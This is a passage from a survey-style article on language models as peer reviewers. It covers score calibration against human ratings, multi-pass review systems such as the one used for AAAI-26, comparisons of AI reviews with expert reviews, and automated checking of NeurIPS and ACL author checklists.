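| Constructive | +1.30 | 1.45 | 1.73 | 0.389 |
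| Critical | +0.75 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 0.403 |
| Domain expert | +1.36 | 1.50 | 1.77 | 0.415 |
| Quick | +1.36 | 1.49 | 1.77 | 0.407 |

The prompt with the smallest error per paper tells the model to act as an area chair. It reserves ratings of 6 and above for papers with clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation, and requires the model to give the lower of two scores when in doubt. This prompt removed most of the inflation in the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the papers.

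The prompt with the closest average nearly gave the model the answer. It stated that reviewers at large conferences typically average 5.0 to 5.5, and instructed the model to form a rating and then usually lower it by about a point. The resulting average was almost exactly right, but this prompt produced the worst ranking of the ten.

The RMSE can be split into a part that comes from general generosity and a part that comes from the scatter of individual errors:

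RMSE² = (average difference)² + (standard deviation of the differences)²

The standard deviation was between 1.13 and 1.18 for all ten prompts, so nearly all of the improvement in RMSE, from 1.86 to 1.17, came from generally lower ratings. Subtracting 1.33 from every rating given with the standard prompt would reduce the RMSE to 1.13, slightly better than with the area chair prompt, and would preserve the standard prompt's ranking, which was the best of the ten. But the 1.33 comes from these same papers and might be wrong for another year or another model.

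A single correction for the whole conference might also be wrong for some subjects. After the study corrected the average and spread of the ratings, all four models it compared still rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points too low and rated papers on the societal side of AI too high.

Instructions about tone also had unintended effects on scores. The critical prompt included an instruction that a critical style must not lower scores mechanically, yet the average rating was more than half a point lower than with the standard prompt. For soundness, the critical prompt produced the average score closest to the human average, but its scores had the lowest correlation with human scores (0.23, against 0.35 for the standard prompt).

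Other studies confirm that a model can agree with human reviewers in one way but not in others. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that GPT-5's ratings of 50 ICLR 2026 papers averaged 6.8, compared with 4.3 for humans, but its ranking of the papers had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with theirs. *Paper Circle* (2026) reports the opposite for four smaller models on 50 ICLR 2024 papers. Their errors were moderate on several scores, but their correlations were mostly below 0.25.

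Since at least 2024, designers have tried to curb generous ratings by giving models more documents. Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, gave models the review form, reviewer guide, code of ethics, area chair guidelines and the previous year's statistics. The GPT-5 prompts in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* also included guidelines and policy documents, but the ratings were still 2.5 points too high.

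Another option is to show the model earlier papers with known ratings. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tried this by retrieving three examples for each new paper from a pool of 100 on which all reviewers had agreed. The method performed poorly, which the study attributes mainly to the choice of examples, since none of the 100 had a rating above 8 and most sets of three averaged near the middle of the scale.

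The right correction also depends on the model. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* gave three models the same instructions for reviewing 300 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median rating of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, as human reviewers did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8. A conference that switched models without changing its form could therefore shift its median ratings by two points.

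### Turning criterion scores into an overall rating

Cortes and Lawrence suspected that some disagreement at NeurIPS came from reviewers weighting the criteria differently. The philosopher Carole Lee described this problem in 2015 as commensuration bias. It makes a paper's acceptance depend partly on whether its reviewers happen to value its strengths.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated the size of the problem from 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026. They worked out the rule by which reviewers as a group turned scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating. Contribution mattered most by far, though the other two also counted. They then compared each reviewer's overall rating with the one this rule would give for the same scores. In a simplified model of the conference, replacing the actual ratings with the rule's would change nearly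 16% of decisions.

This figure partly reflects how close most decisions were. Moving a randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would change the decision on about 30% of papers. Some departures from the rule may also be justified, because three scores from 1 to 4 can't cover every reason to reject a paper. For example, a reviewer who found a fatal error may have been right to give a lower rating than the rule would.

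Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, had proposed learning such a rule from a conference's own reviews. They assumed only that a better criterion score should never lower the overall rating. The program looks for the rule whose ratings are closest to the ones reviewers actually gave, so someone has to define "closest". They considered a family of definitions with two settings, p and q:

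distance = [ Σ over reviewers ( Σ over papers |reviewer's rating − rule's rating|^p )^(q/p) ]^(1/q)

The setting p controls how heavily large gaps count within one reviewer's ratings, and q controls how heavily reviewers with large total gaps count. Since nobody knows the correct ratings, Noothigattu and his coauthors chose the settings by asking what a fair rule should do. They set three requirements, for a simplified conference in which everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criterion scores:

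- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall rating, the rule gives it that rating too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's ratings are at least as high as another's when both sets are lined up in order, the rule does not rate it lower.
- Strategyproofness: reviewers cannot bring the rule's ratings closer to their own opinions by giving dishonest overall ratings.

Only p = q = 1 meets all three. The distance is then the sum of the gaps, and the rule behaves like a median. Suppose three reviewers give 4, 5 and 9 to a paper with a certain set of criterion scores. If the rule has to fit only these ratings, it gives 5, which minimizes the sum of the gaps. Minimizing the sum of the squared gaps would instead give the mean, 6. If the third reviewer exaggerates and gives a 10, the mean rises but the median stays at 5.

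The result applies only to this family of definitions, and a reviewer could still cheat by changing the criterion scores. The learned rule also reproduces the community's priorities, good or bad, so if reviewers give too much weight to impressive results, the rule will too.

Many designers use a simpler rule, a weighted sum of the criterion scores. Kitch and Shah prove that in the worst case this is about as bad as random guessing. For example, a weighted sum cannot represent a reviewer who judges a paper by its weakest point, because a high score on one criterion always makes up for a low score on another. When they simulated preferences of this kind with 1,000 examples, a weighted sum had more than 13 times the error of their more flexible method. With 50 examples it had only 1.2 times the error, because the flexible method had too little data. On real hotel reviews, the flexible method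 reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by only 8% to 12%. A weighted sum may therefore be good enough for predicting noisy ratings, even if it misrepresents how people weigh the criteria.

Language models can differ from humans in how they turn criterion scores into ratings. Kitch and Shah compared about 27,000 human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with reviews by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o was much more consistent than humans in how it turned scores into ratings. The variation that no single rule could explain was 0.32 squared points for GPT-4o, 1.25 for humans and 1.14 for Llama. GPT-4o's rule was also closer to the human one, differing by about 1 point, compared with about 2.3 for Llama's. Some of GPT-4o's consistency may come from using a narrow range of scores, or from a halo effect, in which one general impression determines all the scores.

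Jiang and Ng explain in *Tech Overview* that the model behind the website paperreview.ai scores seven criteria, including originality, soundness of the experiments and value to the research community. A weighted sum of these scores, not the model, gives the overall rating. Jiang and Ng fitted the weights to human ratings of 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested the result on 147 others. Fitting the weights also brings the average rating close to the human average, which the fixed formula for adding points did not do.

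The system's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, and two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. With 147 papers, this difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Noise in a single reviewer's ratings limits both correlations. If two reviewers correlate at 0.41, even a perfect predictor of the opinion they share would correlate with either one at only about √0.41 = 0.64. By this measure, the system predicts the shared opinion about as well as one more human reviewer would.

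It was worse at predicting decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it rated the accepted one higher 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a single human reviewer. Jiang and Ng point out that the human reviewer had an advantage, because the decision depended partly on that reviewer's rating.

A conference usually averages its reviewers' overall ratings, so a scale with few levels produces many ties. ICLR moved from six levels in 2026 to four in 2027. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, 21% of the 2027 papers had an average rating exactly at the acceptance cutoff. When they simulated the 2026 conference with only the scale changed to four levels, the share of accepted papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 63.8% to 61.7%. A weighted sum of seven scores produces far fewer ties, but finer numbers help only if the differences between them are meaningful.

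### Do checklists help language models judge other kinds of text?

Checklists are also popular with researchers who use language models to grade chatbot answers and summaries. *AutoChecklist* (2026) argues that yes/no questions avoid the subjectivity of rating scales and the tendency of LLM judges to be swayed by the order in which they see two answers. CheckEval, a well-known method, breaks a broad criterion such as fluency into yes/no questions and bases the score on the share of yes answers. Another method, RocketEval, gives the questions different weights, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025).

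In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested when such checklists help. They generated checklists in six ways and tried them with eight models. Each model chose the better answer in 885 pairs and rated 250 single answers from 1 to 5, judging every item ten times. The researchers compared using no checklist, always using one, and using one only when the model's judgements without it were inconsistent.

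Checklists often helped models choose between two answers. Six of the eight models did worst with no checklist, and using checklists selectively brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type. When models rated single answers, selective use brought no significant improvement in any combination. Always using a checklist helped some models, but for half of them the most basic type of checklist gave the worst results. No way of writing the checklist was consistently best.

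A review form asks for a rating of one paper at a time, so rating a single answer is the closer match. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a checklist to make a model's ratings of papers more accurate. But the answers in this study were short replies to everyday requests, and a checklist might matter more for a long paper, where a model has more to overlook.

Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for items that made the model agree less with human raters. They found many, but more than 85% of the sample they read seemed to be reasonable questions. Many also matched criteria that people had written for the same task. The human raters may not have applied their own criteria consistently, in which case a model that did apply them would appear less accurate.

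### Is matching human ratings the right target?

This problem affects nearly every result so far, because human ratings were treated as the correct answers. For ICLR 2025, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* calculates an ICC of 0.33 for a single reviewer and 0.66 for the average of a paper's reviewers. About a third of the variation in those averages therefore comes from which reviewers a paper got.

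A model can't predict that part, however well it assesses the paper. With the ICLR 2024 figures used earlier, a model that exactly predicted the average score the whole reviewer pool would give each paper would still have an RMSE of √(2.18 / 3.86) ≈ 0.75. Guessing the same score for every paper would give an RMSE of 1.07. Once a model's average prediction is right, RMSE can measure its skill only between these two values.

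A program can also predict ratings without reviewing the paper. To help with its statistical analysis, *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict a paper's average rating from its text. On papers outside its training data, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings and an average error of 0.79 points. It beat all ten DeepSeek prompts on both measures. But it doesn't identify errors or give reasons, so it could give a high rating to a paper with a broken proof if the paper otherwise resembled ones that reviewers had liked.

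Final ratings also reflect author replies and reviewer discussions, which a model never receives. Arbuzov and colleagues found that as reviewers changed their scores during these exchanges, the correlation between two reviewers of the same ICLR 2025 paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Some of those changes surely corrected mistakes, but greater agreement doesn't prove that the scores became more accurate. When the researchers simulated similar score changes without any new information about the papers, the correlation rose to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

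Human ratings are still a reasonable benchmark for some purposes. If an area chair sees a model's 7 next to human ratings, the 7 should mean roughly what it means from a human. If a conference wants to find submissions that need an extra reviewer, the ranking matters more than the average, which the conference can correct afterwards. Authors who want to improve a paper need to know whether the listed weaknesses are real, and comparing ratings can't show that.

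## Does reviewing one criterion at a time produce better AI reviews?

Some systems focus on finding a paper's faults instead of rating it. Their designers have the model examine one criterion at a time, because a model that checks everything at once may check most of it superficially. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest of these systems wrote the AI reviews for AAAI-26.

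AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review in less than a day. This cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the organisers replaced no human reviewers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so the model in effect filled in only the text fields of a review form.

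### The AAAI-26 system, stage by stage

The system first sets all images in the paper to the same resolution, so that large ones don't exceed the model's input limit. A text-recognition model called olmOCR then converts the paper to Markdown. In early tests with only the PDF, the reviewing model misread mathematical notation and table layouts, so the later stages use both the PDF and the Markdown.

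OpenAI's GPT-5 then makes five passes over the paper:

| Pass | What the model examines | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, the main contribution, and whether the evidence supports it | None |
| Presentation | Clarity, organisation and readability | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics, statistics and reproducibility | Python, for running code |
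| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python, for running code |
| Significance | Novelty and missing comparisons, judged against closely related work | Web search |

In the significance pass, the model may use only published work from leading venues and must ignore preprints. This keeps out unreliable sources, but in a field where most results appear first as preprints, the model could miss the closest earlier work. Each pass includes the prompts and results of all earlier ones, so a misunderstanding in the story pass can spread to later passes.

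Next, GPT-5 combines its findings into a draft with six required parts: the paper's title, a synopsis, a summary of the review, detailed strengths, detailed weaknesses and a list of references. It then checks the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations, and corrects them in a final version.

A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, then checks the finished reviews for missing parts, offensive or biased language, and clues to the authors' identities, as well as signs that the paper broke conference rules. Biswas and colleagues read every review it flagged. They found several papers that had revealed their authors' names and a few with possible ethical problems, such as violations of software licences.

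But o4-mini did not have the paper, so it could detect that a review had no list of weaknesses, but not that a listed weakness was false. Apart from some manual inspection of early results, only GPT-5's review of its own draft checked whether the criticisms were true.

At least the references were reliable. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

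### Did the separate passes find more faults?

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plant faults in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. For example, it could remove an important comparison or misinterpret the data. This produced 783 altered copies, each with one fault. The system reviewed every copy, and the researchers also collected reviews written from a single prompt with no separate passes. Another model then judged whether each review had explicitly identified the fault.

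| Type of fault | Number planted | Found by single prompt | Found by the pass for that criterion | Found in final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found 500 of the faults and the single prompt found 336. The separate passes helped most with story and significance, where the single prompt did worst. They helped least with correctness, where the improvement from the dedicated pass alone could be due to chance (p = 0.058). Without special instructions, the model seems to check equations fairly well, but it often overlooks incoherent arguments.

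The full system also had more time, more tools and a chance to correct itself, so its advantage over the single prompt doesn't prove that separating the criteria helped. Better evidence is that each pass found more faults of its own type than any other pass did. If the passes had helped only by giving the model more time with the paper, the presentation pass should have found about as many story faults as the story pass. The specific questions therefore seem to have steered the model toward particular types of fault. A comparison with five combined general reviews of the same paper would show how much the specific questions matter, but Biswas and colleagues didn't run one.

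### Why the final review lost some findings

The significance pass found 82 of its 154 faults, but the final review reported only 69. Biswas and colleagues confirm that the final review left out faults the pass had correctly identified. They did not test why.

One possible reason is that the model has to combine five sets of findings into a single list of weaknesses, where a doubt about novelty competes for space with a wrong equation. Another is that the model checks its draft against the paper during the self-criticism stage, and may delete claims about earlier research as unsupported because the evidence for them lies outside the paper. A form with a separate field for significance would at least have forced the model to write something about it.

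Some of the omissions may also have been sensible, though a review that left out a trivial fault would still have counted as a failure. Two people independently judged whether a reviewer should mention each of 35 of the planted faults. They agreed that 22 were worth mentioning and 9 were too minor, and they disagreed about the other 4. Both considered 6 of the 7 correctness faults worth mentioning, but only 3 of 7 each for significance and presentation. With only seven faults per criterion, these proportions are very uncertain.

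The benchmark also counts only the planted faults a review finds, not its false alarms. A system that writes more criticisms therefore has more chances to mention the planted fault, even if many of the others are wrong. A model from the same company as GPT-5 planted the faults, so GPT-5 may recognise them more easily than it would recognise mistakes made by researchers.

No human reviewers took the test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial at a general medical journal in which 221 reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses inserted into a manuscript, and 16% found none. The papers and faults differed too much to compare this result directly with the 64% in the AAAI test.

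### What authors and committee members thought

Biswas and colleagues also surveyed the conference's authors, reviewers and area chairs, and received 5,834 responses. Each response concerned one review, either human or AI, and rated statements about it from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the largest differences in favour of the AI reviews, and all three differences against them:

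| Quality of the review | AI average compared with human average |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | 0.67 better |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggested useful improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggested useful improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Was thorough | 0.48 better |
| Avoided overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
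| Avoided technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Avoided wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also contained more technical errors of their own. Both could be true if the AI reviews contained more technical claims. In written comments, respondents complained most often about weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. They also complained about trivial criticisms and excessive length.

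Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and area chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. A review that doesn't change someone's view can still be useful, since it can confirm what they already think or help the authors without affecting the decision.

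People chose whether to answer the survey, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Respondents also knew which reviews came from a model. Since no paper received a review written from a single prompt, the survey can't show whether the separate passes made the reviews more useful.

### Questions that branch

The AAAI system covers the same five criteria for every paper. In *TreeReview* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the questions depend on the paper. The system divides the review into up to five broad questions, on matters such as novelty and method. Each can branch into up to four narrower questions, and each of those into up to three more, for a maximum of 60 questions at the lowest level. For example, a question about the experiments might lead to one about the datasets, and then to one about whether the test data overlaps with the training data.

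The model writes these questions using only the title, abstract and table of contents, because Chang and colleagues wanted the questions to be exploratory and not focus too closely on one passage. It then answers each of the narrowest questions from the three most relevant sections of text, each about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and cites its evidence.

The model then works back up the tree, combining the answers to each group of narrow questions into an answer to the broader question above them. If it doesn't have enough information, it can add up to two follow-up questions and go back to the paper. It writes the final review using the answers to the broadest questions and the paper's full text.

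The follow-up questions let the system investigate problems that aren't apparent from the abstract. But if the search for relevant text misses a crucial paragraph, a wrong answer can pass all the way up the tree. Branching also loses some of the benefits of a fixed form, because an area chair can't easily compare two papers reviewed with different questions, or notice that an important question was left out.

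Chang and colleagues tested TreeReview on 80 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, half of them accepted. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the reviews, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them from 0 to 10. Compared with the best competing method for each quality, TreeReview scored about 12% higher for specificity, 11% higher for comprehensiveness and 6% higher for technical depth. Human experts also preferred its reviews.

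In a separate test, TreeReview produced only a list of criticisms. These overlapped with human reviewers' criticisms 5.7% more than did those from MARG, a system in which several models discuss the paper, and TreeReview processed about 80% less text. Dividing a review into questions therefore doesn't have to take a lot of computation. But the specificity and comprehensiveness results rely on scores from a model in the same family as the one that wrote the reviews, and longer reviews can easily seem more specific and comprehensive.

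### Longer reviews get better marks

People also mistake length for quality. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They took ten reviews of 200 to 300 words and stretched them to between 600 and 850 by repeating instructions and copying in the paper's abstract, which added no new information about the paper's quality. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers to evaluate either an original or a stretched version on a scale from 1 to 7. The stretched reviews averaged 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals, and also scored higher on each individual criterion, including how well the reviewer had understood the paper.

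Authors also favoured reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched reviews that people other than the authors had rated about equally. Authors gave these reviews an average of 4.65 when they recommended acceptance and 3.24 when they recommended rejection. This gap is more than twice the effect of length, although it comes from observational data and not a randomised trial.

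Both biases could have affected the AAAI survey. The AI reviews were longer than many people wanted, and they didn't recommend acceptance or rejection, so authors annoyed by a low human rating had no such reason to dislike the AI review. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, which fits this explanation. But author bias can't be the whole explanation, because committee members had less reason to resent a low rating and still showed some preference for the AI reviews.

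### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives researchers feedback before they send a paper to a journal. They covered 124 papers submitted to the service between 2019 and 2026. RapidPeer pays outside experts to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

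Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper in two ways. In one, it received the human reviewers' exact guidelines and no tools. In the other, it received a prompt written for the model and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. According to a Chinese account, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the second prompt's instructions were to start with the two or three most important problems, leave out pleasantries and padding, and cite only works the model had found online.

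OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews without knowing who had written them. It compared each human review with the AI review of the same paper, both overall and in up to seven areas:

- theory and ideas
- methods
- weaknesses
- framing
- communication
- figures and tables
- sources

GPT-5.5 judged each pair of reviews twice, with the order swapped to cancel out any effect of order. A review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

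No human review won overall. With the special prompt and web search, the AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. The AI reviews won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% in each of the other three areas. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews averaged 8.7 and the human reviews averaged 6.0.

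The widest gaps were for sources (9.55 to 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 to 2.95). Many human reviewers didn't mention the figures. As in the Elsevier pilot, reviewers who skipped a topic may have found nothing wrong, so a low score for figures doesn't prove that they judged the figures badly.

### Did the special prompt beat the human guidelines?

The number of wins gives no sign that reviewing one criterion at a time produced better AI reviews. iFeng's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026) reports that the AI review won all 134 comparisons with only the human guidelines and no web access, two more than with the special prompt. That difference is too small to mean much, and both versions beat almost every human review, so counting wins can't show which one was better.

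AI reviews written with the special prompt and web access averaged 8.7. Those written with neither averaged 8.2 for papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for papers from 2025 and 2026. These scores suggest a small advantage for the special prompt, but King and Worthington changed the prompt and the web access together, and at least some of the improvement must have come from web access. In the comparison on sources, the AI reviews won 62% of the time without web access and 100% with it.

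In both versions, Claude wrote each review from a single set of instructions, without the AAAI system's separate passes for each criterion or its required self-criticism. A strong model can therefore write reviews that a judge prefers to paid experts' without working through the criteria separately. This doesn't contradict the AAAI benchmark, which used an older model and measured whether reviews found particular faults. Neither study tested whether separate passes would help Claude find more faults, or whether newer models need them less.

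### Objections and replies

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) argues that models shouldn't judge the reviews because models think alike. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this objection. They had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments, and GPT-5.5 still never preferred a human review. The human reviews' average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. In another check, Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge, and the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model judged.

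These checks make it unlikely that the AI reviews won because of their tone. But models may also agree on which criticisms are worth making, and rewriting the human reviews doesn't address that. This is a realistic possibility, since *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* summarises research that found AI reviewers agree with one another too much. Using a judge from a different company doesn't help if both companies' models have the same preferences.

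Length is a less convincing explanation. King and Worthington found 44 pairs in which the two reviews were about equally long, and the AI review won all of them. Unless those pairs were unusual in some other way, length can't fully explain the result.

Human judges also preferred the AI reviews. Three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, though each judged only ten pairs. Turner (2026) says in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors did not know one review in each pair came from a model. The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%), which Sina stresses. But if GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time, 87% is just how often the editors chose it. Two editors who each picked the AI review 87% of the time at random would agree on about 77% of pairs, close to the observed 80%, so the editors hardly agreed on which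 pairs were exceptions.

Heng Li mainly objects that the editors in this test hadn't read the papers, so they couldn't judge how deep the criticisms went. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. King and Worthington reply, in part, that GPT-5.5 reached nearly the same result when it had the full manuscript. The AI review won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons.

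They also checked whether the reviews described the papers correctly. A model compared individual claims from the reviews with the manuscript and counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. For example, a reviewer might complain that a paper has no robustness checks when they are in section 5. The test used the AI reviews written without web access:

| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
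|---|---|---|
| Assessments of claims | 956 | 1,039 |
| Assessments that found an error | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one error | 64.2% | 37.1% |

People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted the AI review. This is King and Worthington's strongest evidence, because it depends much less on taste than a choice between two reviews does. It undermines the common argument that AI reviews contain too many factual mistakes to be useful. But a factually accurate criticism can still be trivial, and the check did not measure whether the reviews found the most important problems.

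Erz also reports complaints that the papers were almost all quantitative and that a model had chosen the areas for judging the reviews. The choice of areas can't fully explain the result, since the AI reviews also won when GPT-5.5 compared the two reviews as wholes. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that King and Worthington say they included purely qualitative studies, but accept that the results may not apply outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. They also disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, though the result hardly favours the service, since its human reviewers lost. Erz himself thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts.

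### Studies that point the other way

Some other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. Heng Li cites research by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. King and Worthington mention a comparison of reviews for 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But they also cite a comparison at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from a model. The editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

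The two journal studies don't necessarily conflict, because one examined the points reviewers raised and the other collected editors' ratings of the reviews. A well-written review can score highly while raising fewer distinct points. The choice of model may matter too. King and Worthington expected mixed results because of research on earlier models, and were surprised when Claude did best in every area.

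The team behind CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool from Carnegie Mellon University, also found human and AI reviews more evenly matched. Expert scientists judged the individual points in both. When whole reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is far from King and Worthington's near-perfect record, but it is still impressive because the comparison was with each paper's best reviewer, not a typical one.

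Heng Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't consider AI reviews better than human ones. This is too strong, because respondents to the AAAI survey, which he cites with approval, preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. His better argument is that AI reviews can create a lot of work for authors, because journals usually require them to answer every point, and he has seen a model produce more than 30 points about one paper. AAAI's authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point, so the survey may understate this work. King and Worthington also didn't follow the papers after review, so nobody knows whether Claude's advice improved them more than the experts' advice did.

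Heng Li admits that authors might prefer whichever review requires less work. Designers can also limit the number of points. In a test by its developers on 78 papers, CMU Paper Reviewer made an average of 4.7 points per review, compared with 11.1 and 18.6 for two other public tools. Its precision, the share of points that the benchmark counted as valid, was 95.5%, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for the other tools. A reviewing system can therefore examine a paper in detail and report only some of what it finds, but it may then leave out something the authors needed to know, as the significance faults in the AAAI test show.

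## Can a model check whether a mandatory author checklist was answered truthfully?

Checking an author checklist should be easier for a model than writing a review, because the questions are fixed and the authors have often stated where in the paper to find the evidence. But some questions are about things that no reader could learn from the paper.

### The NeurIPS checklist in 2026

The paper template from NeurIPS (2026) ends with a checklist of 16 questions. They cover:

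- whether the abstract and introduction describe the paper's claims accurately, and whether the paper discusses its limitations
- the assumptions and proofs behind any theoretical results
- whether readers could reproduce the main experiments, with separate questions on data and code, experimental settings, statistical significance and computing resources
- the code of ethics, effects on society, and safeguards against misuse
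- licences for existing datasets, code and models, and documentation for new ones
- instructions, pay and ethics approval in research with human participants
- any important use of language models in the research method

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify each answer in one or two sentences. The justification for a "yes" should point to the relevant section. Justifications were still optional in the NeurIPS (2022) guidelines. Reviewers and area chairs can see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with accepted papers. If a paper lacks the checklist, NeurIPS rejects it without review.

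Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, for instance by saying that error bars would have taken too much computation. In general, neither "no" nor "N/A" is grounds for rejection. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers this and asks them to reward authors who are open about limitations. These rules make honest answers safer, but the template also says that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to the questions about claims and reproducibility, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes" when they are unsure.

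The answers can also be hard to mark as right or wrong. "N/A" can mean that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, so an author who couldn't find a dataset's licence could answer "N/A". But the template gives this same situation as an example of a justified "no".

### What a mandatory checklist enforces

A conference can easily make sure that every checklist question is answered, but finding out whether the answers are true takes much more work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who made up their results could complete it as easily as an honest author.

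ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for computational linguistics, threatens stronger penalties. Its guidelines tell authors to name the relevant section for every "yes" and to explain every "no", and it rejects papers that systematically fail to do so. Incorrect or misleading answers can also lead to rejection without review, according to its announcement *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The announcement also made the answers public for accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing.

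Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 published answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the justifications for "no" to be poor or in bad faith, usually because they were very short or empty. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers, such as denying the use of human participants and then answering "yes" to a question about how the study recruited them. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, and a simple program could catch the conflict without reading the paper.

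A poor justification doesn't prove the answer is false, since an author can truthfully say "no" and not bother to explain. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would prevent empty justifications but not untrue ones. They also cite a study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because better papers meet more criteria, but authors who know about the pattern could still see it as a reason to answer "yes".

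### An early test with GPT-4

*ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether a model can catch false answers, and one of the oldest. Liu and Shah selected checklist questions from 15 NeurIPS 2022 papers that the papers' authors had answered with "yes". They worked out the correct answers themselves, then gave GPT-4 each question with the relevant sections of the paper. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they used the majority answer.

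GPT-4 was right in about 103 of 119 cases (86.6%). The authors answered "yes" in every case and were right equally often, so a program that always answered "yes" would have matched GPT-4's accuracy. But it would have missed all 16 false answers, while GPT-4 gave a different answer for 12 of them (75%).

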